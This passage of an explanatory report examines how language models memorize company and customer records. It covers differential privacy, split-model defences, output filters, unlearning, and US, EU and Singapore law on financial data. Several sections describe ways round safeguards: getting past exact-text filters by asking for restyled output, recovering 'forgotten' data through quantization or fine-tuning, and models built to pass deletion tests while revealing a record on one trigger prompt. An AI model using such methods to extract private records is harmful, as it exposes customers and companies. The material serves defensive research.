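$$\left(k\varepsilon,\ \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right).$$

For 300 emails at ε = 2, the group's ε is 600, and $e^{600}$ is about 10²⁶⁰, so the guarantee is meaningless. For a ten-digit account number at VaultGemma's settings, the limit on the probability of extraction already passes 100% at the twelfth copy. To give the 300 emails a joint ε of 2 by this formula, the developer would have to train with an ε of about 0.007 per email, which would take an enormous amount of noise.

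A more careful calculation helps only a little. Che and colleagues calculated the exact maximum by which *k* copies can raise any 0-to-1 score that an auditor might use to detect memorization. For two copies at ε = 1, the maximum is 0.632, compared with 0.762 from the simple formula. For 300 copies, both are practically 1.

A model may not leak details even when the guarantee no longer holds. When Noor and colleagues trained their four models with ε = 5, they recovered none of the details in 9,600 attempts, including those that appeared 50 times, for which the formula gives an ε of 250. But they tested only some attacks, and differential privacy is meant to protect a company against the others too.

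The alternative is to treat everything from one person as a single unit. Chua and colleagues did this for the Enron emails, with each sender as a unit. The median sender had two messages in the training data and the busiest had 5,049, so a guarantee per message would have protected the busiest sender least. Heavy contributors also have a greater need for protection, because *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* found that they are among the easiest to detect in a fine-tuned model. Chua and colleagues tried two methods. The better one draws a batch of senders instead of messages, averages the gradients from several of each sender's messages, and clips each sender's average.

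They used perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, to measure how much the protection worsened the model's predictions. A perplexity of 20 means the prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 small, an old model with 125 million parameters, reached 18.6 on Enron mail without clipping or noise. Protection per sender raised this to 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) scaled such methods to hundreds of thousands of users, but still with models of only hundreds of millions of parameters.

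Even then, the guarantee protects only what a person wrote, not what others wrote about her. A colleague's complaint about her sick leave belongs to the colleague's unit, and if forty salespeople each mention the discount, it appears in forty units.

Protection per company would cover the discount, but it is hardly practical. VaultGemma's noise averages out over about 518,000 sequences in each batch. If a developer bought the archives of 150 companies, a batch could include at most 150 companies, so the same noise would be roughly 3,500 times larger relative to what the model learns in each step. When a company fine-tunes a model on its own files, that company is the only unit, so a model that barely depends on it has learned almost nothing from the files.

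### What private training costs

VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. Google trained it for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of its own chips, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), by Amer Sinha, Thomas Mesnard and colleagues. Over those steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, roughly four times the size of the dataset. Google based the design on *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), which examines the trade-offs among computing power, privacy and quality. The study found that the best balance was a much smaller model and much larger batches than a developer would otherwise choose.

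| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google describes the gap as about five years of progress. But a test using 50-token prefixes and suffixes from roughly a million training passages found no memorization, even when it allowed for small differences. The privacy guarantee is narrower than this result suggests, because a document could appear up to seven times in the training mixture and the accounting treats each repeat as a separate unit.

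Private pretraining also doesn't protect records added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without privacy protection, it reproduced 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times. A company therefore has to make the fine-tuning private as well, and Noor and colleagues measured the resulting loss in accuracy. The next table gives their models' results on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

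| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping without noise | Private, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.8% | 80.7% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.5% | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 74.6% | 78.3% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 54.1% | 63.9% | 32.4% |

The privately tuned VaultGemma scored 32.4%, no better than guessing among three possible answers, so it is unsurprising that it leaked nothing. Gemma 2 is better evidence for the method because it also leaked nothing but could still do the task.

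Clipping alone barely reduces accuracy, but it doesn't reliably prevent leaks. It cut Llama's leak rate at ten copies from 64.4% to nearly zero, but at fifty copies the clipped model leaked every detail. Gemma 3 leaked more with clipping (83.3%) than without it (61.7%).

These accuracy losses are probably larger than necessary. Noor and colleagues used a batch size of 64 and the same learning rate throughout, which makes the comparison fair but works poorly for private training. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models (2021)* used the older model RoBERTa-Large and reported 87.8% on the same test at ε = 6.7, compared with 90.2% without privacy. A firm with plenty of data and a simple classification task might lose only a few percentage points.

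Writing accurate text is harder. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles written after its original training, then had it write articles on the same subjects. An automatic checker compared each claim in the generated articles with the real article. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were right after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16, and 31.6% at ε = 8. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 did not improve its accuracy on these topics.

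The private models made false statements about what they had failed to learn, instead of leaving it out. This could matter more to a company than the lost accuracy, because a support model that hasn't learned the refund limit may confidently make one up. Some of this is unavoidable. A model can't reliably repeat a policy that appears in only one document if the privacy guarantee limits how much any one document can influence the model.

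### Combining two fine-tuned models

*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, February 2026) describes a method intended to avoid that drawback. It splits the training data in two and fine-tunes one model on each half. For each query, both models compute probabilities for the next token, and the system gives a token a high probability only if both models do. A record in one half can influence only one model, so the other model's low probability overrides the record's effect.

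In their example, the next token is a digit. The first model has memorized the record and gives the digit 0 a probability of 0.91 and every other digit 0.01. The second model was not trained on it and gives each digit 0.1. An older method takes the smaller of the two probabilities for every digit and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the digit 0 a probability of 0.53. The newer approach divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean before taking the smaller values. The first model's values become 58 for the digit 0 and 0.64 for the rest, and the second model's are all 1. The smaller values are then 1 for the digit 0 and 0.64 for the rest, and after rescaling the digit 0 has a probability of 0.15. If all ten digits of an account number behaved like this, the chance of producing the number would fall from 39% with the first model alone to about 6 in a billion with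 the newer approach.

Fine-tuning slightly shifts the probability of nearly every token, which weakens the mathematical bound. Segal and colleagues therefore add a step that keeps each fine-tuned model's probabilities for only the ten tokens where its difference from the original model matters most, and uses the original model's probabilities for the rest.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 3,000 examples in each half and 50 passes over the data, a setting chosen to cause heavy memorization. One dataset paired invented names with ten-digit ID numbers. Given a name, an unprotected model produced the full number 73% of the time, compared with 15% for the older method and less than 0.1% for the new one. Accuracy at predicting the next token of unseen text didn't fall on any of the three datasets where they measured it. The protected system still retained some trace of the training data.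 When an attacker supplied the beginning of a mathematical abstract from the training data, the system got the next token right 46% of the time, compared with 84% for an unprotected model and 38% on abstracts that the model had never seen.

The paper's provable guarantee assumes that, for every sensitive record, at least one of the two models trained on neither that record nor anything equivalent to it. Company mail violates this assumption. A random split of the 300 emails would put the discount in both halves, so both models would learn it and neither would prevent the other from reproducing it. Segal and colleagues suggest keeping similar examples in the same half, but leave the problem of near-duplicates open. They also cite earlier work in which related methods kept much of their protection when the halves overlapped by up to a third.

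The proof limits how much more likely the protected system is to produce a token than a comparable system that never saw the record. That limit includes a factor that Segal and colleagues expect, but do not prove, to be small for most prompts. The method also doesn't protect a stolen copy, because the thief can query each half's model separately. The method looks most useful for a hosted model trained on records that rarely repeat, such as individual case files.

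### Filtering outputs

The last defence checks each answer before the user sees it. A developer can do this without keeping the original emails, by storing fingerprints of short word sequences and blocking any answer that matches several in a row. But anyone who steals the fingerprints of ten-digit numbers can recover the numbers by computing the fingerprint of every possible one and looking for matches.

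Filters for exact text are also easy to get around. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that asking for the same passage in a different style, such as all capitals, could get it past a filter. Filters are still worth having against accidental leaks, and they are quick to update when someone discovers a problem, but they don't help once someone has a copy of the weights.

### Deleting a record from a trained model

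A former employee may demand that a company erase her data, or a supplier may prove that a broker had no right to sell the supplier's contracts. The company can easily delete the files. If it kept its fine-tuning in a separate LoRA file, it can delete that too and fine-tune again without the disputed records. Removing a record's influence is difficult if the record was used to train the main weights of a large model.

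Retraining from scratch without the record is the only method certain to remove it, and for a frontier model that means repeating the whole pretraining run. In 2019 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation. It splits the data into, say, twenty parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model that saw it, which takes a twentieth of the computation. However, twenty models that each saw a twentieth of the data usually perform worse than one model that saw all of it. If copies of the record are in all twenty parts, the developer has to retrain all twenty models, and the deletion works only if it finds every copy.

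Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. Typically, the developer trains the model to make the unwanted text less probable, while continuing to train it on other text to preserve the rest of what it learned. This may take hours rather than months. The model should then behave as if it had never been trained on the record, but the developer can seldom check this directly, since that would require retraining a model without the record for comparison, which the developer was trying to avoid.

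Unlearning often only suppresses the text. In 2024, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter could make it reproduce verbatim passages from the books, though the encyclopedia text didn't contain them. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need new data. When they rounded the weights of unlearned models to 4 bits each, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge the models could produce rose from 21% to 83%. Unlearning had probably changed the weights so slightly that rounding erased the changes.

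Whether recovery succeeds depends on what the attacker fine-tunes with. In the "Sleeping Secrets" experiment, fine-tuning on a model's own guesses recovered almost nothing extra after unlearning. A developer that tests only one recovery method therefore hasn't shown that others would fail.

Che and colleagues show that a model can pass a common deletion test and still contain the record. The test measures the probability the model assigns to the deleted record. They built billion-parameter models that pass it but still print the record word for word in response to one particular prompt. Only someone who controls the training run could build such a model, so an honest developer is unlikely to produce one by accident. The finding matters when a regulator or a former business partner has to take a developer's word that a record is gone.

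Differentially private training makes deletion partly unnecessary. By definition, a model trained with a small ε is already close to one that never saw the record, at least if the privacy guarantee treats that record as a single unit.

### Whether a model contains personal data

Deletion law depends on someone being able to say where the data is, and experts disagree on how to describe what model weights hold. *VaultGemma* states in a footnote that a model does not "contain" its training data in the sense of holding a copy, but has memorized attributes of the data and can, in certain cases, generate it. Cooper, by contrast, describes memorized training data as stored in some form in the weights. The two descriptions barely differ on the facts. Nobody can read an email directly in the weights, but that is also true of a compressed file, and people still say the file contains the email. A stronger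 objection to saying that a model contains its training data is that it returns only a small part of that data, whereas a compressed file returns everything put into it. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a model contains a particular record.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and regulators judge each model separately.

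By this standard, Noor and colleagues' ordinary models would clearly fail if the phone numbers belonged to real people. VaultGemma has no detectable memorization, so there would be a good case for passing it. Fine-tuned models should generally be less likely to pass than pretrained ones, because membership inference works markedly better on them (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Data Privacy*).

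Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a language model stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, and that these are not personal data. On this view, someone whose details appear in an answer could complain about the answer but could not demand changes to the model. That would spare developers from retraining a model for every request, but it fits badly with the extraction results. A model that can complete a particular person's phone number after training on it, and not before, has stored more than general relations between word fragments.

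EU law has since moved toward both looser and stricter rules on personal data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that data with the names replaced can be personal for a company that can reverse the replacement but not for one that can't. Two months later the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the General Data Protection Regulation. Under the same proposal, a developer that discovers sensitive data, such as health details, in a model would have to remove it or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep it from appearing in outputs. Such a rule would accept output filtering as a substitute for deletion, and it presupposes that a model can contain personal data. In July 2026, however, the European Data Protection Board adopted a stricter test for anonymous data.

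### Orders to delete models

Under Opinion 28/2024, a regulator that finds unlawful training can order a developer to erase the unlawfully used data and, if that isn't enough, the model itself. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already obtained such deletions. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica covered algorithms derived from data the company had harvested from Facebook users. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum had to delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms based on data collected from children without their parents' permission, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar term in 2023.

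The FTC bases these orders on the principle that a company shouldn't keep the benefit of data it obtained unlawfully. The orders therefore don't depend on what the model contains or whether anyone can extract a single photo from it. This approach is simpler to enforce than a test of memorization, and it gives buyers of company records a strong reason to check where an archive came from.

It is less clear how the FTC would apply this to a general model. Everalbum's models existed because of the disputed photos, whereas one company's emails might make up a hundred-thousandth of a general model's training data. Destroying the whole model would then punish the developer far more than it gained from the emails. But exempting large models would reward developers for mixing unlawful data into larger datasets. Deleting the fine-tuned version, or retraining from a checkpoint saved before the records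 were added, would often be a reasonable compromise. Most of the FTC's orders came from settlements, so courts have had few chances to decide how far the power extends.

### Whether memorized text is a copy

Copyright courts have had to decide whether memorized training data in a model's weights counts as a copy, a question the FTC could avoid. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI, whose models had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the memorized lyrics in the weights were themselves copies, even though they existed only as numerical values, because people could make them readable with technical help. It also held that the EU copyright exception for automated text analysis did not cover such copies.

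A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that the company's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was not an "infringing copy", because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had recognizable lyrics in front of it, while Getty's argument in London did not depend on the weights storing its photographs. Both rulings came from first-instance courts.

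In the United States, two rulings from June 2025 left the question open. Judges in San Francisco found that Anthropic's and Meta's training of models on books was fair use. In Meta's case, experts couldn't get the model to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

If memorization can decide a case, how it is measured matters legally too. Cooper reports that current and prospective plaintiffs have asked him about the "Alignment Whack-a-Mole" study, hoping to use its figure of 85–90% of a book as evidence. Besides the short matches already described, he points out that the procedure generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, and that a phrase produced once counts everywhere it occurs in the book. He also distinguishes memorization from market substitution, which is whether people could use the output instead of buying the original. Even if a model has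 memorized a whole novel, getting the text out of it might be slow and expensive.

For company records, substitution is seldom the issue, since nobody sells copies of a supplier's emails. Copyright may not help the supplier much anyway, because it protects the wording of an email and not the discount mentioned in it. A model that reveals the discount in different words does the same damage.

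## Rules on financial records

Copyright rarely helps a supplier whose discount leaks, and it helps a bank's customers even less. Financial law protects some kinds of customer records much better than copyright does. A US bank can sell its customers' mortgage files to an AI developer after notifying the customers, but if it reports one of them for suspected money laundering, it may reveal that only to a short list of authorities.

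Most of these rules predate language models. The US statutes and regulations below restrict disclosure, use or trading, and none mentions training. How they apply to a model therefore has to be inferred from their wording, and courts have barely tested this. The few statements that address AI directly come from supervisors, mostly as advice.

### Customer data in the United States

The main federal law is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Section 502 bars a financial institution from disclosing nonpublic personal information about a consumer to an unaffiliated company unless it meets notice and opt-out requirements, according to the banking agencies' summary in the Federal Register's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information* (2000). The detailed rules for banks and many other lenders are in Regulation P, whose current text is in eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation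 P)* (2011). Nonpublic personal information includes what people tell a bank to get a product, information from their transactions, and even the fact that they are customers. A support ticket about a declined card payment would normally qualify. Files on loans to companies, or to individuals for a shop or a farm, would not, because the regulation covers only products for personal, family or household use.

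To sell customer records to an AI developer, a bank must describe such disclosures in its privacy notice and give customers a reasonable chance to opt out, for example 30 days after mailing the notice. If its earlier notice didn't mention this kind of buyer, it must send a revised one first. If customers don't respond, the bank may sell their records. In the regulation's example of a joint account, John opts out and Mary does not, so the bank may disclose information about Mary but not about John or about the two of them together. The bank would therefore have to exclude emails about their joint mortgage from the sale.

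States can be stricter. California generally requires a customer's written consent before a financial institution shares such information with an unaffiliated company.

A bank doesn't need to offer an opt-out when it hires a contractor to work on its behalf, but the contract must forbid the contractor from using the information for anything else. This exception fits a contractor that fine-tunes a model for the bank's own use. The exception would be hard to apply to a contractor that also trains a general model for other customers, since that training is not a service to the bank.

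Another exception covers the sale of a business or an operating unit, and a bankrupt lender might try to rely on it. The argument is weak if the buyer wants only the lender's chats and tickets, not its loans. Even if a court accepted it, the buyer could use the information only for the activity the exception covers, presumably running the acquired business.

These limits on reuse bind the recipient too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1016.11 Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information* gives the example of a company that buys a customer list outside the exceptions. The company may use the list for its own purposes, but may pass it to another company only if the original seller could lawfully have done so. By inference, a developer that buys records after customers had a proper chance to opt out may train on them. But if its model later reveals a customer's balance to a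 stranger, the developer has probably disclosed the information unlawfully, because the customer had no chance to refuse that disclosure. Customers can also opt out at any time, and the developer's right to pass on a record depends on that choice, so an opt-out after training could make the model's later answers unlawful.

Regulation S-P, also published in the eCFR, sets similar opt-out and reuse limits for firms that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates, such as brokers and investment advisers.

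Regulation P treats de-identified data much more loosely than the Spirit contract does. It excludes information that does not identify a consumer, and gives the example of "blind data" without personal identifiers such as names, addresses or account numbers. A bank could argue that deleting those fields is enough, but this would protect people poorly. In 2015, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, without names or account numbers, and found that the places and days of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. The better reading is that data which readily points to one person does identify a consumer, even if the bank has deleted those fields. But the regulation sets no test for this, and its example supports the bank's argument.

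Customers generally can't sue under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Regulators enforce it, and a customer harmed by a leak has to rely on state law or on a contract with the bank.

### Security and breach notices

The same act requires financial institutions to protect the customer information they hold. For firms outside banking supervision, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers, the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule specifies how. Seward & Kissel's *90-Day Warning* notes that private funds and advisers exempt from SEC registration also remain subject to the rule. A firm must restrict access to customer information, supervise its contractors, and dispose of the information within two years of last using it to serve the customer, unless it has a legitimate reason to keep it. It must also notify the Commission within 30 days of discovering that someone has acquired unencrypted information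 on at least 500 consumers without their authorization. Banks follow similar guidelines from their own regulators.

The SEC's amended Regulation S-P applies to brokers, investment companies, registered advisers and transfer agents, which keep records of share ownership. Larger firms, including advisers managing more than $1.5 billion, have had to comply since 3 December 2025, and the rest since 3 June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Mondaq's *New SEC Cybersecurity Rules Begin to Take Effect* reports that the SEC refused trade associations' request for a delay.

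Suppose a contractor hosts a customer-service model that it fine-tuned on a broker's tickets, and an intruder breaks in and extracts customers' login details. According to the SEC's *Enhancements to Regulation S-P*, a guide for small firms, the broker's procedures must ensure that the contractor reports the breach to the broker within 72 hours of learning of it. The broker must tell the affected customers within 30 days of learning of the incident, unless it investigates and finds that substantial harm or inconvenience is unlikely. The broker may have the contractor send the notices but remains responsible for them.

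The duties are less clear if the model gives one customer's login details to another without a break-in. The broker's duty to notify covers any unauthorized access to sensitive customer information, so it probably applies. The 72-hour deadline concerns a "breach in security", and an ordinary chatbot answer may not be one. A careful broker would write the contract to cover both break-ins and leaks through ordinary answers. A leaked balance might not require a notice, because sensitive information means information whose exposure could cause substantial harm or inconvenience, such as an account number together with a security code.

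Unlike the contractor, a developer that bought the tickets outright provides no service to the broker and doesn't hold the records on the broker's behalf. The 72-hour deadline therefore doesn't seem to apply, and the broker probably has no duty under these amendments to notify customers of the developer's leak. State breach laws may cover some of these leaks. All the deadlines also start only when someone becomes aware of an incident, and leaks from a model's weights are easy to miss.

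### Suspicious activity reports and examiners' findings

A bank can't give some of its records to a developer even if every customer agrees. US banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction above a certain amount, usually $5,000, involves money laundering or certain other crimes. The Bank Secrecy Act forbids the bank and its staff to reveal the report to the people involved. The regulations also make the report and any information that would reveal its existence confidential, with no exception for reports with the names removed.

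A bank can train a fraud detector on the transactions behind a report under the ordinary privacy rules, because they are not secret in the same way as the report itself. But if the bank marks each transaction "reported" or "not reported", anyone who sees the data learns which customers it reported. An email saying "we filed on this account in March" also reveals that a report exists. The bank should remove such messages itself, because letting an outside contractor search for them could be an unlawful disclosure unless the contractor is helping with the bank's compliance work.

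A model could break the confidentiality rule for suspicious activity reports without quoting from one. For example, a customer might ask why her transfer is late, and a model trained on compliance notes might answer that the bank has reported it. That answer would reveal that a report exists, which the law is meant to keep secret. Wilful violations can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and the bank can also face civil penalties.

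Confidential supervisory information consists of examination reports, supervisors' ratings of a bank, and related correspondence. Supervisors keep it secret partly so that banks will be candid with examiners, and partly because news of a poor rating could cause depositors to withdraw their money. Under the rules of the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, this information remains the regulator's property even when in the bank's files. A failed bank therefore can't sell it with the rest of its archive.

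The Federal Reserve lets a bank share confidential supervisory information, such as an examination report, with a contractor if the work requires it and a written contract limits how the contractor uses it. That might cover fine-tuning a closed model for the bank's compliance staff, but a developer training a model for the public would need the regulator's permission. Removing the bank's name from an examination report doesn't solve the problem, because the restrictions still apply to the report and a few details about the bank's loans may reveal its identity.

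### A model that hints at a merger

Material nonpublic information is information that investors don't have and would consider important in deciding whether to trade. US law mainly forbids people to trade on it, or to pass it on for others to trade on, in breach of a duty. The law doesn't generally forbid a company to share it.

Suppose a bank is advising Alder, which secretly plans to buy Birch for $50 a share. Birch currently trades at $36. A contractor replaces the company names in the bank's deal emails with project names, then fine-tunes a model on the emails. The bank sells outsiders access to the model. Three weeks before the deal is announced, an investor asks the model which company Alder should buy, and it suggests Birch at about $50 a share.

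Dana can't tell whether the model has memorized something or made a sensible guess, but the answer may still be valuable. Say she thought there was a 1% chance of this merger. If it is planned, a model trained on the emails would name Birch half the time, while a model with no such emails would name it 2% of the time. The odds of a merger, given the answer, are then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{0.50}{0.02}\approx 0.25,$$

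which is a probability of about 20%. A one-in-five chance of gaining $14 is worth $2.80 a share, nearly 8% of the current price. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether news of a possible merger is material depends on both its probability and its size. The bank's emails would easily qualify. Whether the model's hint does is more debatable, since it resembles the speculation that analysts publish every day.

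The bank disclosed the emails to the contractor and then, through the model, the hint to Dana. Alder could sue the bank for breach of confidence. The SEC could also act without finding anyone who traded, because US brokers must maintain and enforce procedures reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information. If the bank's brokerage arm released a model trained on live deal emails without testing it for leaks, the SEC would have a strong case. Regulation FD, which restricts selective disclosure, is less useful here because it applies to companies that issue shares and people acting for them. It could matter if Alder had trained the model on its own emails.

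Who may trade depends mostly on who owes a duty to whom.

| Who has the hint | Relevant US rule | May they buy Birch shares? |
|---|---|---|
| A banker on the deal | Duty to the bank and its client | No |
| A trader at the bank who knows the model used deal emails | Duty to the bank | No |
| The contractor's engineer | Promise to keep the emails confidential | No |
| Dana, in an ordinary merger | She owes no duty to the companies or the bank | Probably |
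| Dana, if Alder is preparing a tender offer | SEC Rule 14e-3 | No, if she has reason to know the source |
| Someone who lied to get the hint | General ban on securities fraud | Uncertain |

Two Supreme Court decisions probably leave Dana free to trade in an ordinary merger. *Chiarella* (1980) held that having inside information does not in itself create a duty to stay out of the market. Under *Dirks* (1983), someone who receives a tip is liable only if the tipper breached a duty for personal benefit and the recipient knew or should have known about the breach. A bank that carelessly releases a model has not tipped Dana in that sense. Rule 14e-3 is stricter for tender offers, which are made directly to shareholders. Once the buyer has taken substantial steps towards the offer, the rule bars trading by anyone who has inside information and knows, or has reason to know, that it is nonpublic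 and came from either company or someone acting for it. An answer that mentioned "the deal team's emails" would give Dana reason to know. The last row of the table rests on *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), in which a federal appeals court held that a hacker who misrepresented himself to get information could be liable without owing anyone a duty. Whether lying to a chatbot is similar enough remains open.

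An investigator would have to show that the deal emails were in the fine-tuning data and that they caused the answer. The investigator can use logs to establish what the model told Dana, and comparing the model with one trained without those emails would help show whether they caused the answer. To prove fraud, the investigator must also show that the trader had a duty or used deception, knew the relevant facts, and acted with intent or extreme recklessness.

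This risk is greatest when a bank keeps fine-tuning a model on current mail. Archives from failed companies are usually old enough that the deals in them have closed or collapsed. People can now trade on narrower information than news of a merger. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes options that pay $1 if, for example, a company's quarterly revenue reaches a set figure. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, worries that employees will use inside information to trade these options and event contracts. A model that leaked only a sales forecast would be useful to such a trader.

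### Keeping records for years

Financial firms have unusually complete archives because regulators require them. US brokers must keep business communications for at least three years and their main ledgers for six. Investment advisers must keep most required records for five years, as must banks with copies of suspicious activity reports. Many firms began archiving texts too after US regulators imposed more than $2 billion in penalties for business conducted over unrecorded text messages.

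These rules exist so that regulators can reconstruct what happened. A firm complies by storing the records and producing them on request. The rules neither require nor forbid training a model on the records, so whether a firm may do so depends on the privacy, secrecy and contract rules that apply to each record. Since a broker must preserve the original or be able to recreate it, de-identifying records creates a second archive that the firm must also protect.

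When the required retention period ends and a firm no longer needs a record, it should securely dispose of the customer information in it. A model trained on the record before then may still reproduce some of that information, and it is disputed whether this makes the model a copy. Deleting the records also makes it harder to test the model for leaks, because the firm may no longer have the original text to compare with a suspicious answer.

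### The European Union and Singapore

The General Data Protection Regulation limits how a company can use personal data beyond the purpose it was collected for. A bank that recorded payments to run an account needs a legal basis for training a model on them. It also has to show that training is compatible with the original purpose, unless it has consent or a specific law allows the new use. Training a general model for other people to use would be hard to defend as compatible, though the regulation doesn't mention it specifically. Under the EU's second payment services directive, apps that gather a customer's accounts in one place may use the data only for the service the customer explicitly requested, which seems to exclude training a general model.

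The data protection regulation doesn't cover information about companies as such, but bank secrecy rules, which remain national law, often do. In Luxembourg, bank staff who reveal a client's secrets can face criminal charges, while in Germany the duty of secrecy comes mainly from the contract between the bank and its customer. A developer buying the same kind of loan file in both countries would need separate legal advice for each.

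The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, governs the technology that financial firms depend on. A bank that uses an outside technology provider remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. Its contract must cover the protection of its data, where the provider processes it, and how the bank gets it back. The bank must send its supervisor an initial report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. These rules fit a provider that hosts a bank's fine-tuned model, but they probably don't cover a one-off sale of an archive, because the buyer isn't providing the bank a technology service.

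Dana would be worse off in the EU, where the Market Abuse Regulation bars anyone from trading on information that they know, or ought to know, is inside information, even if no one breached a duty. Singapore's securities law also applies to outsiders, but the prosecution has to prove more about what the outsider knew.

Singapore's Banking Act forbids banks to disclose information about their customers, whether individuals or companies, except as the act expressly allows. The exceptions include disclosure with the customer's written permission and, under conditions, disclosure for outsourcing the bank's operations. Without customers' permission, selling their records to a developer to train a public model fits neither exception. An individual who breaks the rule can face up to three years in prison and a fine of S$125,000. However, information that is not referable to any named customer or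 group of named customers is not customer information under the act. De-identification is therefore more useful to a bank in Singapore than to one in the EU, where data without names may still be personal.

### Supervisors' advice on generative AI

FINRA has come closest to addressing training directly. Its list of effective practices in *Third-Party Risk Landscape*, part of its 2026 oversight report, includes contract terms that prohibit sensitive firm or customer information from being "ingested into a third-party vendor's open-source GenAI tool." This advice isn't binding, and FINRA doesn't explain whether "ingested" means training on the data or entering it in a prompt. The advice also mentions only open-source tools, although a vendor with a closed model can train on customers' data just as easily. A firm would do better to prohibit both uses explicitly, whatever kind of model the vendor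 runs.

In the same 2026 report, FINRA recommended testing generative AI tools for privacy problems and monitoring their output logs, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The most common use FINRA had seen was summarizing and extracting information from documents, which usually requires no training on client data. FINRA also warned that AI agents working with sensitive data might unintentionally store or disclose it. Almazora notes that by FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, a quarter of member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. In that report, FINRA suggested giving agents narrow access to systems and keeping detailed logs of their actions.

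The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, named the leakage of customer data to third-party generative AI tools as a risk when it proposed guidelines in November 2025, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* adds that, under the proposal, a bank that hired an AI provider would remain responsible for the resulting risks. The final guidelines kept that principle, holding institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when another company developed or runs it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The authority issued the guidelines on 7 October 2026, but they take effect only on 7 October 2027, as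 Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports. Until then, the Banking Act's secrecy rules are the main protection for customer data.

FINRA also recommends procedures for a vendor to return or destroy a firm's data when the contract ends. If the vendor has fine-tuned a model on that data, the contract should also require the vendor to delete the fine-tuned weights and forbid merging them into a model that serves other customers.

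## Rules on operational and employee records

Financial rules mainly protect customers. Many of a company's other records would be dangerous or valuable in the wrong hands, and removing names does little to protect them, as with Spirit's commercial secrets. A description of how an airport screens catering trucks could help an attacker, and a drawing of a turbine blade could help a foreign air force.

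For a buyer, an important difference among the US rules on these records is whom they restrict. Some restrict anyone who holds the information, while others restrict only the government agency that received it and leave the company free to do what it likes with its own copy.

| Records | What the rules aim to prevent | Do they restrict the company's own copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation security measures | Attacks | Yes |
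| Voluntary aviation safety reports | Crews hiding their mistakes | No, though agreements with staff and the regulator may |
| Detailed designs of energy infrastructure | Attacks | Only through separate standards for the power grid |
| Technology with military uses | Transfer to foreign states | Yes |
| Trade secrets | Unfair competition | Yes, if the secret belongs to someone else |

### Aviation security

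Sensitive security information is unclassified information about transport security that the government restricts. The U.S. Code section *Sensitive security information* requires the Secretary of Transportation to prohibit disclosure that would invade personal privacy without good reason, reveal confidential business information, or harm transportation safety. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has parallel rules covering airlines' security programmes, screening procedures and vulnerability assessments.

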